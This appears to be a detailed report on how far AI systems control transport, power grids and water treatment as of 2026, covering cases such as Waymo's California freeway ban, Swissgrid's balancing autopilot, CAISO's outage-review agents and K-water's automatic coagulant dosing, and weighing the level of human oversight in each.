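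AI that plans the moves for a whole terminal would have wider authority than AI that drives one truck. Ferrovalle, which runs a rail freight terminal in Mexico City, has chosen an AI optimisation platform from the software company INFORM to automate its yard, equipment and train operations. *Ferrovalle selects INFORM for smart yard* (Strong, 2026) reported this as a plan in September 2026. The platform will act within limits if it sends jobs straight to the equipment, or on approval if a dispatcher has to confirm each job.

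The financial case for such projects is still uncertain. *AI commercial returns questioned…* (Bylett, 2026) reported that Boston Consulting Group and an industry committee had found a widening gap between the port industry's adoption of AI and its commercial returns. That gap could slow the spread of AI control, although "adoption" can also mean using AI for forecasting or paperwork.

### Driverless freight trucks

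Driverless freight on public roads is still small in scale. Trucks from Aurora, a US developer, had covered 440,000 miles by June 2026, according to *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026). A long-haul driver covers roughly 100,000 miles a year, so the total equals four or five years of one person's work.

Orders for driverless trucks are much larger than deployments so far. The freight carrier Hirschbach has agreed to buy 500 Aurora-equipped trucks. Roush, which builds them, aims to be producing 1,000 a year by the end of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026). Even if Roush meets that target, these trucks will carry a very small share of the more than 30 million tons of goods that Paxton says move by truck across the United States every day.

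Kodiak, a competitor, planned to start driverless long-haul service by the end of 2026. In September, Kodiak AI (2026) reported that its safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough to use, was 93% ready. That figure measures progress through the company's own list, not the probability that a truck will drive safely. On 1 December, Kodiak was still approaching its first driverless highway run (Fisher, 2026, *Inside Kodiak AI's push toward driverless long-haul freight*).

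California was at an earlier stage. Aurora and Kodiak received the state's first permits to test autonomous trucks in August 2026, days after the Teamsters union sued to repeal the rules (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). A truck under test may have a person at the wheel, and "autonomous" mileage can include those trips. The software acts within limits whether the supervisor is in the cab or an office, but a person in the cab can brake at once, while one in an office probably can't brake in time to prevent a crash.

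### Waymo loses the freeways

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, launched a paid ride service around Phoenix in December 2018, at first with trained staff at the wheel. It opened driverless rides to the public there in 2020, and by November 2026 its driverless cars were carrying passengers in more than a dozen US metropolitan areas. The cars control their own speed and steering, but Waymo limits the areas and types of road they can use.

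Waymo had let its cars use freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). The five were the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred driverless Waymo cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Two incidents led to the order, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and a Waymo car on Highway 280 in San Francisco had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions at the construction site.

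*California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that similar incidents had occurred on 18 May, and that an earlier restriction and a round of corrective steps had not solved the problem. Despite that headline, California's order applied only in California. Waymo chose to pause freeway rides in its other markets while it reviewed the cars' performance. Safety problems had already halted its freeway rides in California once before in 2026, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

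Waymo's cars kept carrying passengers on city streets. The company also said it would continue testing with trained specialists, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026). Waymo lost permission only for freeways, and to get it back, it has to show the DMV that it has fixed the problem.

The DMV objected specifically to Waymo's cars repeatedly entering active construction zones, where the people most at risk were road workers. The ban doesn't mean that the cars are more dangerous than human drivers overall.

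Cars in a fleet run the same software, so they can share a weakness, which may be why three of them entered the same closure. The shared software also makes a fleet easier to restrict. Waymo could take all its cars off the freeways by changing where they were allowed to go, whereas no authority could change the habits of every human driver in five metropolitan areas at once.

Deciding to revoke the access took much longer. The ban came in November, almost six months after the incidents in May, and in that time the DMV and Waymo tried narrower remedies. The DMV also could not control the cars directly, so it changed a permit and Waymo changed what the cars did. The case is good evidence that a regulator can withdraw access when a company cooperates and its vehicles obey it, but it doesn't show what would happen if an AI system resisted its operator, because nothing in the incidents suggests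 that these cars did.

Revocation also caused little disruption, because passengers could take a slower route or another car. A similar ban would disrupt a freight company much more if it had replaced most of its drivers with driverless trucks, so a regulator might hesitate longer before imposing one.

Waymo's driverless cars come closer than the cooling systems to disproving the narrowest claim, that no AI has unsupervised authority over an essential service. Nobody approves the cars' individual movements, and at freeway speed a remote employee could rarely prevent a crash. But Waymo and its regulators can restrict the service. Although it is large, the cities where it operates have other transport, and people do not yet depend on it as they depend on electricity or water.

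### Language-model agents

General-purpose language models have had much less authority over transport and warehouses than the single-purpose software that drives these cars and trucks. Amazon's Project Eluna, which the company planned to pilot at a Tennessee warehouse in the 2025 holiday season, reads data from across a building and answers managers' questions, such as where to move staff to avoid a bottleneck. Amazon calls it an "agentic AI system", but the output Greenawalt describes is a recommendation, which puts it at the advise level. The system redirects staff only if managers follow its advice, and it does not control any robots.

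None of the published accounts of Felixstowe, Ferrovalle, Aurora and Kodiak discussed above describes a language-model agent that dispatches vehicles or controls a terminal. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because coverage of these companies focuses on the vehicles and includes little about the office software.

Amazon's new version of its Proteus robot, shown in June 2026, comes closest to write access. The current version works at 25 US sites, only in loading areas, where it moves carts of up to nearly 400 kg. The new one can work across the warehouse floor. A worker tells it in ordinary language what needs doing, and it works out "the priority, the route, the timing", according to Scott Dresser, the head of Amazon Robotics, quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026). That report does not explain which model interprets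 the instruction or what checks its plan before the robot moves. Amazon expects to bring the new version to Europe in the first half of 2027.

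## Electricity grids: from advice to automatic action, 2019 to 2026

The narrowest claim is that no AI has unsupervised authority over an essential service. AI that acts on a power grid is more directly relevant to this claim than driverless cars are.

Grids relied on automatic control long before machine learning. Power stations follow fixed rules to adjust their output to the grid's frequency within seconds. Software with a learned component now makes some decisions that control-room staff used to make, such as how much reserve power to call on and when.

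### Batteries and household devices

Grid batteries were an early case of automatic action. Their owners earn money by charging them when electricity is cheap and discharging them when it is expensive, and prices change too often for a person to make every decision. Tesla's Autobidder software, which was trading for a large battery in South Australia by 2020, places the bids and dispatches the battery. Octopus Energy, a British supplier, uses its Kraken platform to control customers' devices, such as home batteries and car chargers. Systems like these typically use machine learning to forecast prices and demand, and a mathematical optimiser to turn the forecasts into a schedule.

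A single household device hardly matters to a grid, so companies combine many of them into a virtual power plant, a group of small generators, batteries or loads that software manages as if it were one power station. The capacity involved ranges from trivial to very large. *Transnet BW, Tennet und Viessmann* (ee-news.ch, 2026) describes a German pilot in which a heating manufacturer and two grid operators connected just over 100 household heat pumps to the operators' systems to test whether adjusting them could relieve overloaded lines. *How far can AI improve China's power grid?* (Dialogue Earth) cites a forecast that virtual power plants in Shanghai, Jiangsu and Guangdong that use data centres' energy storage could cut peak demand by 3.5 gigawatts in 2026, roughly the output of three large nuclear reactors.

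It is hard to establish how much of this automation uses machine learning. The German pilot tested the connection, which would work the same way with or without AI behind it. In Shanghai, one virtual power plant responded to a cold snap forecast by sending a manufacturer an instruction to use less electricity. A local newspaper called AI the "brain" of such plants, but the abilities it credited to AI, estimating consumption and predicting prices, are forecasting tasks. Gao Hongchao, who works on a national research project on virtual power plants, told Dialogue Earth that the plants' integration with AI was at a very early stage and had not yet produced very good results.

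### Balancing energy

A Swiss case is much better documented. Swissgrid, which runs the country's extra-high-voltage grid, has to keep generation equal to consumption at every moment. The grid's frequency falls below 50 hertz when consumption exceeds generation, and rises above it when consumption is lower. A large deviation can damage equipment or cause widespread power cuts.

Suppliers and traders plan their generation and consumption in blocks of 15 minutes, but weather forecasts are wrong and power stations break down. Swissgrid makes up the difference with balancing energy, also called control energy. It pays power stations, batteries or large consumers to produce or use more or less than they had planned. Swissgrid's *Balancing Roadmap Switzerland* describes three levels of reserve:

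- Primary reserves respond within 30 seconds. Power stations across continental Europe measure the frequency themselves and adjust their output without waiting for a signal.
- Secondary reserves take over within about five minutes. Swissgrid sends the participating plants a signal every second, and they follow it automatically.
- Tertiary reserves take about 15 minutes. Swissgrid chooses when to activate them, and they free the secondary reserves for the next surprise.

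Only the tertiary level required regular human decisions. Operators had to estimate the coming imbalance and decide whether to buy tertiary energy in advance, which is usually cheaper, or let the secondary reserve absorb the imbalance. They made this decision several times a day, typically for up to 100 megawatts (MW) but sometimes for 300 or 500 MW, according to BKW's *Flexibility is the new currency of the energy system*. The growth of solar power made the decision harder because errors in solar forecasts tend to run in the same direction for hours.

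### Swissgrid's Optimizer

Swissgrid started work on a tool for this decision, the Optimizer, in November 2023, after several master's theses had shown that there was money to save. Swissgrid's *BGM Partner Meeting 2025* (2025), a set of slides for the companies that trade on the Swiss grid, explains how it works. A machine-learning model trained on two years of past data forecasts the imbalance. An optimiser then chooses the cheapest combination of reserves to cover it, using a calculation that people specified rather than one learned from data.

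When Swissgrid's Optimizer went live in May 2024, it only gave advice. Steiner's *Artificial intelligence in grid operations* reports that control room staff, who had been activating balancing energy for decades, doubted that a machine could do it better. They hardly used the tool, partly because it took so much time. Swissgrid brought in interns to help in the control centre and increase its use. The teams then decided to try full automation, and between January and May 2025 they changed the Optimizer so that it activates balancing energy itself.

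Unlike Google's operators, Swissgrid's had not asked for automatic control. Six months after the switch to automatic control, a tool they had barely used before was performing 96% of balancing energy activations.

In the November 2025 slides, the average error in forecasting the imbalance was 51 MW for the autopilot and 81 MW for the system operators, and projected annual costs were €198 million with the autopilot and €256 million with the operators. An error of 51 MW is still large when most activations are below 100 MW. Swissgrid's *2025 financial year* (2026) reports savings of around €20 million in 2025, less than the almost €39 million that eight months at the projected rate would have produced. The two figures may rest on different methods, and the first half of 2025 had fewer extreme imbalances than a year earlier, which would have left less to save.

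Part of the saving comes from taking what Swissgrid called the "riskier, but economically optimal path". For example, the Optimizer might expect a shortage of 80 MW and buy that much tertiary energy in advance. If only 50 MW turns out to be missing, the grid has 30 MW too much, and Swissgrid has to pay for an adjustment in the opposite direction. These counter-activations rose by about a tenth under the autopilot. The total cost still fell because the autopilot used about a quarter more of the slower, cheaper reserves and over a quarter less of the expensive secondary reserve.

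Swissgrid's documents describe the Optimizer's authority differently. The text of the *Annual Report 2025* describes it as "making recommendations" for the use of control energy, which would put it at the advise level. Steiner writes that the tool decides which control energy is needed and activates it fully automatically, while operators regularly check the results. The 96% figure and the press release on the financial year support Steiner's version. The annual report may be describing the whole year, including the months before the autopilot.

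### What holds the Optimizer back

According to Swissgrid's press release, the Optimizer automatically activates the best product "up to a certain threshold". The release does not give the threshold, which determines how much is left to people. A threshold of 100 MW would leave the unusual days to them, while one of 500 MW would let the Optimizer handle nearly everything.

The market also limits what the software can do. Swissgrid owns no power stations, so the Optimizer can only call on energy that suppliers have offered, and the suppliers run the equipment. *Electricity never stops flowing* (Ferraro, 2025) describes a control room staffed around the clock by a team that includes a balancing specialist. A plant gets at least two and a half minutes' notice before it must start changing its output, and then has ten minutes to reach the full amount, so someone watching closely would have several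 minutes to notice a strange order.

Swissgrid's project page, *Optimizer Autopilot*, doesn't describe a procedure for when the software fails. The grid still has a fallback, because the primary and secondary reserves respond to the actual frequency whatever the Optimizer orders. If the Optimizer buys too little, the secondary reserve fills the gap at a higher price, as long as the gap is smaller than the reserve.

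Since January 2026, the Optimizer has also had to predict how companies will respond to new price rules. Until then, Swissgrid charged companies for any deviation from their schedules, even one that helped the grid. The new rules reward helpful deviations. When the grid is short of power, a company may now deliberately produce extra while the Optimizer orders reserves for the same shortage, leaving the grid with too much power.

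Swissgrid's data scientists expected "fundamental challenges" from this, because the model had learned from two years in which companies had no such incentive. A model trained only on recent data would handle the new reactions better but do worse the rest of the time. The data scientists proposed using both models and combining their forecasts with a third. They also proposed alarms and joint training for staff. Learned forecasters in general can become unreliable when people change the rules, even if the software stays the same.

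In April 2026, the autopilot was still running and Swissgrid was hiring people to extend it. Swissgrid's *ML & Optimization Engineer* (2026), a job advertisement, describes the company as the first European transmission operator to run such a system and says the role involves work on several connected modules. The ideal applicant loves the speed of "vibe coding", which means having a language model write much of the software, but knows that in critical infrastructure the final details must be "rock solid". General-purpose AI may therefore help write the system's code even if it never sends the system commands.

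The Optimizer can also reach more plants without any change to its software. Swissgrid planned to lower the minimum bid for tertiary energy from 5 MW to 1 MW in mid-2026, which would let smaller plants take part. In a pilot that began in June 2025, groups of solar installations offered to reduce their output on request. By October the pilot included 75 installations offering up to 26 MW, and Swissgrid had used them in 272 quarter-hours. The slides also mention unstable communication and installations that cut more power than Swissgrid had asked for, so even a correct order can produce the wrong result.

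Another Swiss system has more direct access to equipment but appears to involve no machine learning. BKW's grid company calculates every minute how to run its network with the smallest losses and the right voltages. Bulletin.ch's *Den Netzbetrieb mit Modellen optimieren* (2025) explains that a script automatically sends only the results worth acting on to transformers and generators, because applying every result would wear out the transformers' switches. A survey of AI in Swiss grids would probably leave this system out because it is a mathematical optimiser, even though it has write access.

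### California's outage agents

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's grid, uses language-model agents daily, but only to advise. Companies must submit a request before taking a power station or line out of service, usually for maintenance, and staff check whether the grid can manage without it. As reliability coordinator for much of the western United States, CAISO receives over 500 new requests for generators and 200 for transmission equipment every day. Analysts spend about 40 hours in total reviewing one day's outages.

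In 2025, CAISO began piloting Genie, a set of agents from the software company Open Access Technology International. Latitude Media reported that CAISO's operators were testing four agents separately that July, because language models can invent information and mistakes are easier to find one task at a time. One agent searches requests and their attached notes for important keywords and flags discrepancies. Another compares each request with past outages. Others compile nightly reports or find relevant passages among hundreds of operating procedures.

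By the summer of 2026, Genie was in production. Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* reports results that CAISO's Gopakumar Gopinathan gave in a conference talk. Each night, before the reviewers start work, the agents analyse more than 500 requests for the next day in under eight minutes. The reviewers see the evidence behind every recommendation and make the final decision.

Khuhro is a senior vice president of OATI, and his article ends by promoting the product, so CAISO's figures reach the public through the company that profits from them. CAISO sounded more cautious during the pilot, when one of its senior advisers told MIT Technology Review, in a remark that Latitude Media quotes, "I don't want to overhype it", although he could imagine agents doing a lot more. OATI told the same outlet that California would be the first state to actively manage power outages with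 AI. The agents analyse requests to take equipment out of service, and no published account describes them approving a request or switching anything off.

Some parts of Genie are called "autonomous agents". They can start work when something happens on the grid, without waiting for a question, but they only analyze, monitor and advise.

Advice can still affect the grid if reviewers come to depend on it. When asked at the conference what happens if a model misses a critical event, the panel proposed testing the AI against older methods and keeping people in the loop as a second check. That check works only if reviewers still look carefully at requests the software did not flag, and they have a reason not to, because relying on the software saves 40 hours of analysis. Khuhro gives figures for the time saved but none for missed problems.

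Other American institutions on the panel also kept people between their models and the grid. Alex Anderson of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory warned that language models make up categories of data and sometimes ignore instructions. In the laboratory's design, an agent uses conventional physics-based software to calculate the power flows, and then to check an action before recommending it. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which the power industry funds, wants AI to help with decisions and actions in control rooms but would preserve manual control.

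### Power stations and dispatch in China

A dispatch system being piloted in eastern China goes well beyond advice. State Grid, which runs the network in most of the country, trained the system by reinforcement learning and is testing it in Xinchang County. On 12 June 2026, hot weather and strong sunshine produced so much solar power that electricity began flowing backwards through the local network. The system ordered hydropower units to stop and changed how five power lines were operating, which ended the reverse flow, according to Xinhua's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026).

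If that account is accurate, a learned controller has commanded both power stations and lines on a public grid, whereas in the Swiss system only the forecast is learned. Xinhua, China's state news agency, describes the commands as instant and automatic but doesn't mention what limits apply or whether a dispatcher could have stopped them. It also reports that the area used about 32% more of its renewable energy than a year earlier. Other changes over the year, such as new solar panels, also affect that figure, so it is weak evidence of the controller's effect. The company plans to expand the system's applications in the province.

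In December 2025, China Huaneng Group announced that a new control system at a gas power station in Shanghai could start the station's units, connect them to the grid, adjust their output and shut them down "without any human intervention". This sounds more dramatic than the previous example, but it may involve less AI. CGTN's *China commissions first smart unmanned control system* (2025) describes an "intelligent brain" that anticipates changes and adjusts its control strategy, and reports that every key measurement stayed within its required range during test runs.

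CGTN's report doesn't establish whether the system is a learned controller. Engineers have long automated the start-up of gas turbines with fixed sequences, in which each step begins when the previous one meets its conditions. A system that links these sequences and adds a predictive model could also match the whole description.

Most of the AI in Chinese dispatch centres seems to work alongside people. State Grid's branch in Jiaxing has an assistant called Qihang, which detects faults, makes phone calls, and drafts and sends work orders. China Daily reports that a dispatcher used it to deal with a line fault hours after a typhoon came ashore. In a pilot in one city, Qihang cut the time dispatchers spent looking for information by 30%. It is not reported to control switches, but it can send instructions to repair crews, who change the equipment. China's planning agency wants at least five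 specialised large language models deeply embedded in the energy sector by 2027, and assistants like Qihang could meet that target.

Gao gave Dialogue Earth a legal reason for this caution. Current law can't assign responsibility for an AI tool's mistakes, so a grid that puts reliability first can't make full use of AI for dispatch, and "mostly it's used to assist in decision-making". Xinchang's pilot is an exception, but it covers only one county.

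Two other experts doubted that giving AI more authority would achieve much. Zhang Shuwei, an economist at the Draworld Centre think-tank, said that Chinese generators stand ready to follow orders, so prices vary little and better predictions earn little money. He also argued that AI can't settle who should lose power in a shortage, because that is a value judgement. Anders Hove of the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies noted that long-term contracts fix most transfers between provinces. Software that predicts a shortage in one province may be unable to bring in power from another, however much local equipment it controls.

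State Grid's planned robot purchases are larger than any of these pilots. *China plans to invest billions on a robot army* (Yang, 2026) reports that the company intended to spend 6.8 billion yuan (about $1 billion) on around 8,500 AI-enabled robots in 2026, according to an internal plan seen by the Chinese outlet Jiemian. About 5,000 are robot dogs for inspecting substations and lines, which requires only read access. Humanoid and two-armed robots would do riskier work, including maintenance on ultra-high-voltage lines. They can alter the equipment they touch, but the plan as reported gives them no role in deciding how power flows. It also doesn't show how many robots are in use.

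### Voltage control in Texas and the Genesis Mission

In the United States, the published examples of AI acting on electrical equipment are smaller. Sandia National Laboratories, a government research centre, built a controller that keeps voltage steady by adjusting inverters, the devices that connect solar panels and batteries to the grid. Utilities usually do this with mechanical switches, which are slower. *As data-center demand grows, Sandia advances AI controls to keep voltage steady* describes how the team first tested the controller in simulation, then connected it to real inverters and a simulated grid in the laboratory. The laboratory test exposed the controller to late messages and slow data links, which simulations tend to miss.

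The team then ran it at two sites in Lubbock, Texas: a wind-power test facility and a university microgrid (a small local network) that includes a data centre. The controller changed settings in real time within the equipment's limits. At one site, where voltage normally ran about 5% too high, the team compared a day with the controller to a day without it. Voltage was closer to the target on the day with the controller, but this is thin evidence of a benefit because weather and demand could have differed between the two days. The trial is stronger evidence of access, since the software did adjust the devices.

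Sandia presents this work as an example of what the Genesis Mission, a US Department of Energy programme that applies AI to difficult problems in science and technology, is for. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the mission also funds AI tools for managing grid operations, studying new connections faster and supporting operators in real time. Funding a tool for "grid operations" doesn't establish what it will be allowed to change, and the tools that support operators sound closer to Genie than to Sandia's controller.

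Utilities can be equally vague about agents. Santee Cooper, a public power and water utility in South Carolina, announced in September 2026 that it would use Google's AI for weather and financial forecasts. Its finance chief said that a one-degree forecast error can change demand by about 100 MW, and that emergency power can cost up to $100,000 an hour. She also said the utility would use agentic AI to carry out multi-step processes autonomously, but the utility declined to tell Utility Dive (2026) which ones. They could be harmless tasks, such as preparing budgets. New York's utility regulator faced a similar lack of information on a larger scale, and that month it ordered the state's utilities to list every use of AI in their operations.

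### Data centres that adjust their demand

AI can also affect a grid by controlling consumption. Cutting consumption by 50 MW has the same effect on the balance between supply and demand as generating another 50 MW, so software that controls a very large consumer has some of the same influence over the grid as software that controls a generator. Data centres are becoming such consumers. Their demand in the United States could rise from 31 GW in 2025 to 66 GW in 2027, according to a Goldman Sachs forecast cited by Utility Dive.

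A data centre can reduce its demand by delaying some computing jobs, running its cooling differently, or switching to batteries and backup generators. Modelling by Boston University researchers suggests that AI workloads can vary by 18% to 55% of their average power use while still meeting users' requirements. For AI workloads averaging 100 MW, that would be 18 to 55 MW, about the size of an ordinary call for tertiary energy in Switzerland. Data centres have a strong reason to offer this flexibility, because a utility may connect them sooner if they do.

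Emerald AI sells software that connects utilities with data centres. When a utility asks for a cut in demand, the software turns the request into targets the data centre can meet, then reports whether it met them. The company's head of product, Mansi Shah, told Utility Dive that "utilities retain full dispatch authority". Both sides agree on the limits beforehand. The utility specifies how large a cut it may request, how much notice it will give, how often it may ask and how long each cut can last. The data centre sets minimum levels that protect its critical work under all circumstances.

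Shah also said the software does not directly control either party's operations, and described it as coordinating "approved flexibility actions". But if the data centre's systems carry out the software's targets automatically, the software is acting on a large electrical load within limits, as a virtual power plant does. The utility has authority over when to ask for a cut and how big it may be, but not over how the software divides the cut among computing, cooling, batteries and generators, or what happens if the software reduces demand when nobody has asked.

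That second possibility matters more as the loads grow. A sudden, unrequested drop in demand of several hundred megawatts would leave the grid with too much power, and reserves would have to correct the imbalance, as they do when a power station fails. EPRI's most valuable category of flexible data centre responds to sudden changes on the grid, which leaves the least time for a person to check each response. Experts told Utility Dive that cautious utilities and impatient data-centre operators had still not agreed on who should control what.

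## Water and wastewater: where AI sets pumps and treatment, 2020 to 2026

Like data centres, water utilities can move some of their electricity use to cheaper hours. They fill reservoirs at night and let them drain during the day, so pump scheduling was an obvious early job for software. AI now also controls the dosing of the chemicals that make drinking water clear and safe, and aeration, which blows air into wastewater so that bacteria can break down the pollution.

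Staff have more time to catch some mistakes than others. A reservoir usually holds hours of supply, so they can see its level falling long before the taps run dry. Aeration tanks are so large that a change in airflow takes a while to affect the water, which gives staff time to notice a bad setting but also delays any correction. Chemical dosing has less margin for error. Later treatment steps and continuous measurements catch many dosing errors, but staff can't recall water once it has left the plant.

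### Pumps and reservoirs

Software was setting water production levels well before the current interest in AI. Conventional controls change a treatment plant's output whenever the reservoir level moves, so production trails demand by a few hours. Predictive control forecasts demand and lets the reservoir absorb the peaks, which keeps production steadier. *Better water quality and higher energy efficiency* (Bakker and Vreeburg, 2013) compared the two methods at five full-scale Dutch supply systems in 2011. Predictive control used 1.0 to 5.3% less energy, and the water was 12 to 28% less cloudy. By 2012, predictive control ran more than half of the Dutch water supply.

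The engineering firm Royal HaskoningDHV says it supplied the Dutch utility WML with an "autopilot" that sets how many wells and filters are on, without operator intervention. Like BKW's grid software, the autopilot has write access but might not count as AI.

In Britain, United Utilities tried a machine-learning platform in Oldham for 12 weeks in 2018. Digitalisation World's *United Utilities signs AI deal* reports energy savings of 22%, much more than in the Dutch experiments, but does not give the baseline. The platform helped people decide how to run the pumps, so it was probably at the advise level.

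The French company Purecontrol says its software directly controls drinking-water pumps at one-minute intervals, using forecasts of demand and of how many hours each reservoir will last. According to its *Optimisation du pompage et du stockage*, the operator sets constraints, such as how much water the utility may take from a source. That puts the software at the "act within limits" level. The company advertises best-case energy savings of 25%.

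Pump-scheduling software needs constraints beyond electricity cost, because minimising cost alone could lead it to switch pumps too often and leave water standing in tanks. *The Pump Scheduling Problem* (2022), which released three years of data from a water system run by people, points out that a schedule must avoid both, because frequent switching wears out pumps and standing water declines in quality.

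### Aeration

Purecontrol also controls aeration at the Beaurade wastewater plant in Rennes. Isle Utilities' *Cutting Wastewater GHGs* describes a trial there in which sensors in the tanks measured nitrous oxide, a powerful greenhouse gas that treatment gives off. A second company's model predicted when emissions would rise. Purecontrol's software used that prediction and electricity prices to issue new aeration setpoints every minute, while keeping the treated water within legal limits. The local authority, Rennes Métropole, chose whether the software should favour lower costs or lower emissions.

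The plant used about 20% less electricity. Isle ran the programme behind the trial, and its account omits the trial's length and what takes over if the software fails. Rennes Métropole's later decisions are better evidence that it was satisfied. It extended the arrangement to 2028, and the software went into two more plants, at Saint-Erblon in 2025 and Betton in 2026.

California's Eastern Municipal Water District tried AI at a plant that treats about 26,000 cubic metres of wastewater a day. The plant's ordinary controller opened and closed air valves according to the oxygen in the water, but the tanks responded so slowly that operators usually had to step in every day. The AI predicts how much oxygen the incoming waste will need and continually adjusts how the controller responds.

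Rockwell Automation reports that the system it supplied cut the air delivered to the tank by up to 31%. The district ran the old control for one month and the AI for another, so differences in the weather or the wastewater could explain part of the reduction. The district has kept using the AI, and a manager there estimates savings of about $100,000 a year, more than half of which depends on also lowering the oxygen target.

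This AI seems to have a narrow form of engineering access, since it can only retune one control loop and cannot rewrite the control program. Rockwell does not describe a fallback, but the old controller is still in place underneath, so staff could presumably return to it.

Peer-reviewed evidence is scarcer. *Real-scale demonstration of digital twins-based aeration control policy optimization* (Heo, Oh and colleagues, 2025) notes that few researchers have demonstrated AI at a full-scale wastewater plant. The plant in this study used bacteria that remove nitrogen with relatively little air, as long as two nitrogen compounds stay in the right proportion. The researchers built a mathematical model of the plant and used it to develop a control policy with a method inspired by reinforcement learning. The software held the proportion at its target without human control and cut electricity use by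 16.7%. But the plant handled only about 400 cubic metres a day, and the software saved less than $20,000 a year.

Some reported savings may owe little to machine learning. SUEZ's *Driving Energy Efficiency and Operational Control at Elancourt WWTP* reports a 15% cut in energy use at a French plant and credits "real-time" optimisation, a term that covers both machine learning and conventional software. *Wastewater Membrane Bioreactors*, a 2026 review of plants that combine bacteria with fine filters, warns that people make machine learning seem more mature than it is by crediting it with savings from conventional process models.

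### Drinking-water chemicals in South Korea

In at least one publicly reported case, AI appears to set chemical doses for drinking water without human approval. K-water, South Korea's state water company, runs a plant in Hwaseong that can treat 260,000 cubic metres a day, enough for several hundred thousand people. Operators used to choose the dose of coagulant, a chemical that makes fine dirt clump together and settle, from laboratory tests, reference tables and experience. They took more than 30 minutes to respond to a sudden change in the water.

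*K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025), a presentation by a K-water employee, describes the replacement. Sensors measure the incoming water's temperature, acidity, cloudiness and conductivity. The software sorts the water into one of ten types, including "heavy rainfall" and "excessive algae", and predicts the dose using models of past data. It then doses the water itself, monitors the result and corrects the dose, repeating its analysis every one to five minutes. Other models set the chlorine and ozone doses, the intake valves and the filter schedule.

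Visitors from other Asian utilities saw the plant in October 2024, and their staff-training network, A1-HRD (2025), reported that human involvement in the AI-calculated doses was "minimal". Operators may still confirm some of them. *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant Background*, published by the infrastructure certification scheme Blue Dot Network, says the plant has operated since 2022 and that its chemical use is 14% lower and its power use 10% lower. None of the three accounts explains what range of doses the AI may set, who can overrule it or what happens if it fails. The plant has 25 employees who work in teams of four, so people are there to intervene.

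Blue Dot Network also says that the system "eliminates reliance on manual intervention during crises", such as muddy water after heavy rain. Speed helps most in a crisis, but the model's one to three years of training data may not include a storm as bad as the next one. K-water's separate categories for rain and algae only partly solve this problem.

K-water's expansion programme covers 43 plants, but it is unclear how many of them dose automatically. Shin reports annual savings of about $6.8 million as already achieved, whereas Blue Dot Network projects almost the same amount for when all 43 plants have the technology. Nearly half of the sum comes from cheaper inspections, which don't require write access.

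The city of Daejeon announced that AI would set and control the coagulant dose at its Wolpyeong plant from May 2025. The expected saving is about 5%, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Daejeon Waterworks Headquarters Begins Full Operation of AI-Based Automatic Coagulant Injection System*. In December 2025 a state research institute demonstrated its own autonomous treatment control, as the same newspaper reported in *Maintaining Tap Water Quality with Fewer Chemicals*. Busan plans an AI-run plant for 2029.

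The search for automatic dosing consisted of only two web queries, both about South Korea. It found automatic dosing there, but other countries may have it too.

K-water's software at Hwaseong comes closer than Swissgrid's Optimizer to unsupervised authority over an essential service, because it changes the water directly, while the Optimizer places orders with other companies. Whether the software is unsupervised depends on how quickly the team on duty would notice a wrong dose, and K-water has not published that information.

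### Few staff, old equipment and outside suppliers

Most water utilities are much smaller than K-water. The United States has roughly 50,000 community water systems, and only 493 of them serve 100,000 people or more, according to *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Drinking Water Operations* (2023). The paper's survey went to large utilities because they were the most likely to have AI. Of the 49 that responded, 12 had used some form of it, but none had a fully integrated system in continuous operation. Respondents most often cited uncertain returns and a lack of expertise as barriers.

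Water utilities are still short of money and staff. AWWA's *Infrastructure replacement, financing remain top challenges for water industry* (2026), a summary of the American Water Works Association's annual survey, reports that only 43% of utilities were well able to cover their operating costs from what they charge. The engineering firm Black & Veatch surveyed more than 600 people in the US water industry in 2026. Of those whose digital projects had not met most of their goals, 71% blamed staffing and 48% blamed old data and systems. Respondents rated their expertise in data science and AI at 1.78 out of 5.

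Utilities also have a legal reason to be careful, because they must meet limits on what is in drinking water and treated wastewater. A saving on chemicals is worth little to a utility that breaches those limits. Operators in the 2023 survey wanted people to keep making the critical decisions. One worried that staff who relied on AI would not learn how to do their jobs in an emergency "if the AI system went down".

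Staff shortages slow projects that a utility has to run itself, but they make outsourcing more attractive. Emerson sells remote supervision and control of water systems "at the fraction of the cost of an operator's time". In California, Rockwell's data scientists programmed the water district's AI remotely. Purecontrol says its pumping software needs no new sensors or other outside hardware, so old equipment may hinder suppliers like this less than the surveys suggest.

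These examples show that suppliers are offering remote control to short-staffed utilities, but they don't show how many utilities have accepted. None of the surveys reports the share of utilities whose pumps or treatment an outside company controls. Isle says utilities are cautious about handing decisions to a third party, and it considers Rennes Métropole's ability to choose the software's goal an essential reassurance.

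Purecontrol's *Dynamic management of pumping stations* claims more than 500 sites. The company also offers to cut electricity use at many of them at once, a service that a grid operator may pay for, as with a virtual power plant. A fault in the company's software could therefore affect many towns' pumps and the grid at the same time. Each supplier's connection also needs protection from intruders, and some have already tried to get into a utility in Monterrey, Mexico.

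### Whether water lags too far behind to matter

WaterWorld's *The State of Asset Management in Water & Wastewater* (2026), a survey of 100 professionals about managing equipment, found that just 2% of utilities use AI at scale. This seems to fit the water sector's reputation for adopting technology late, but the figure rests on about two answers and is weak evidence of how often AI controls pumps and treatment.

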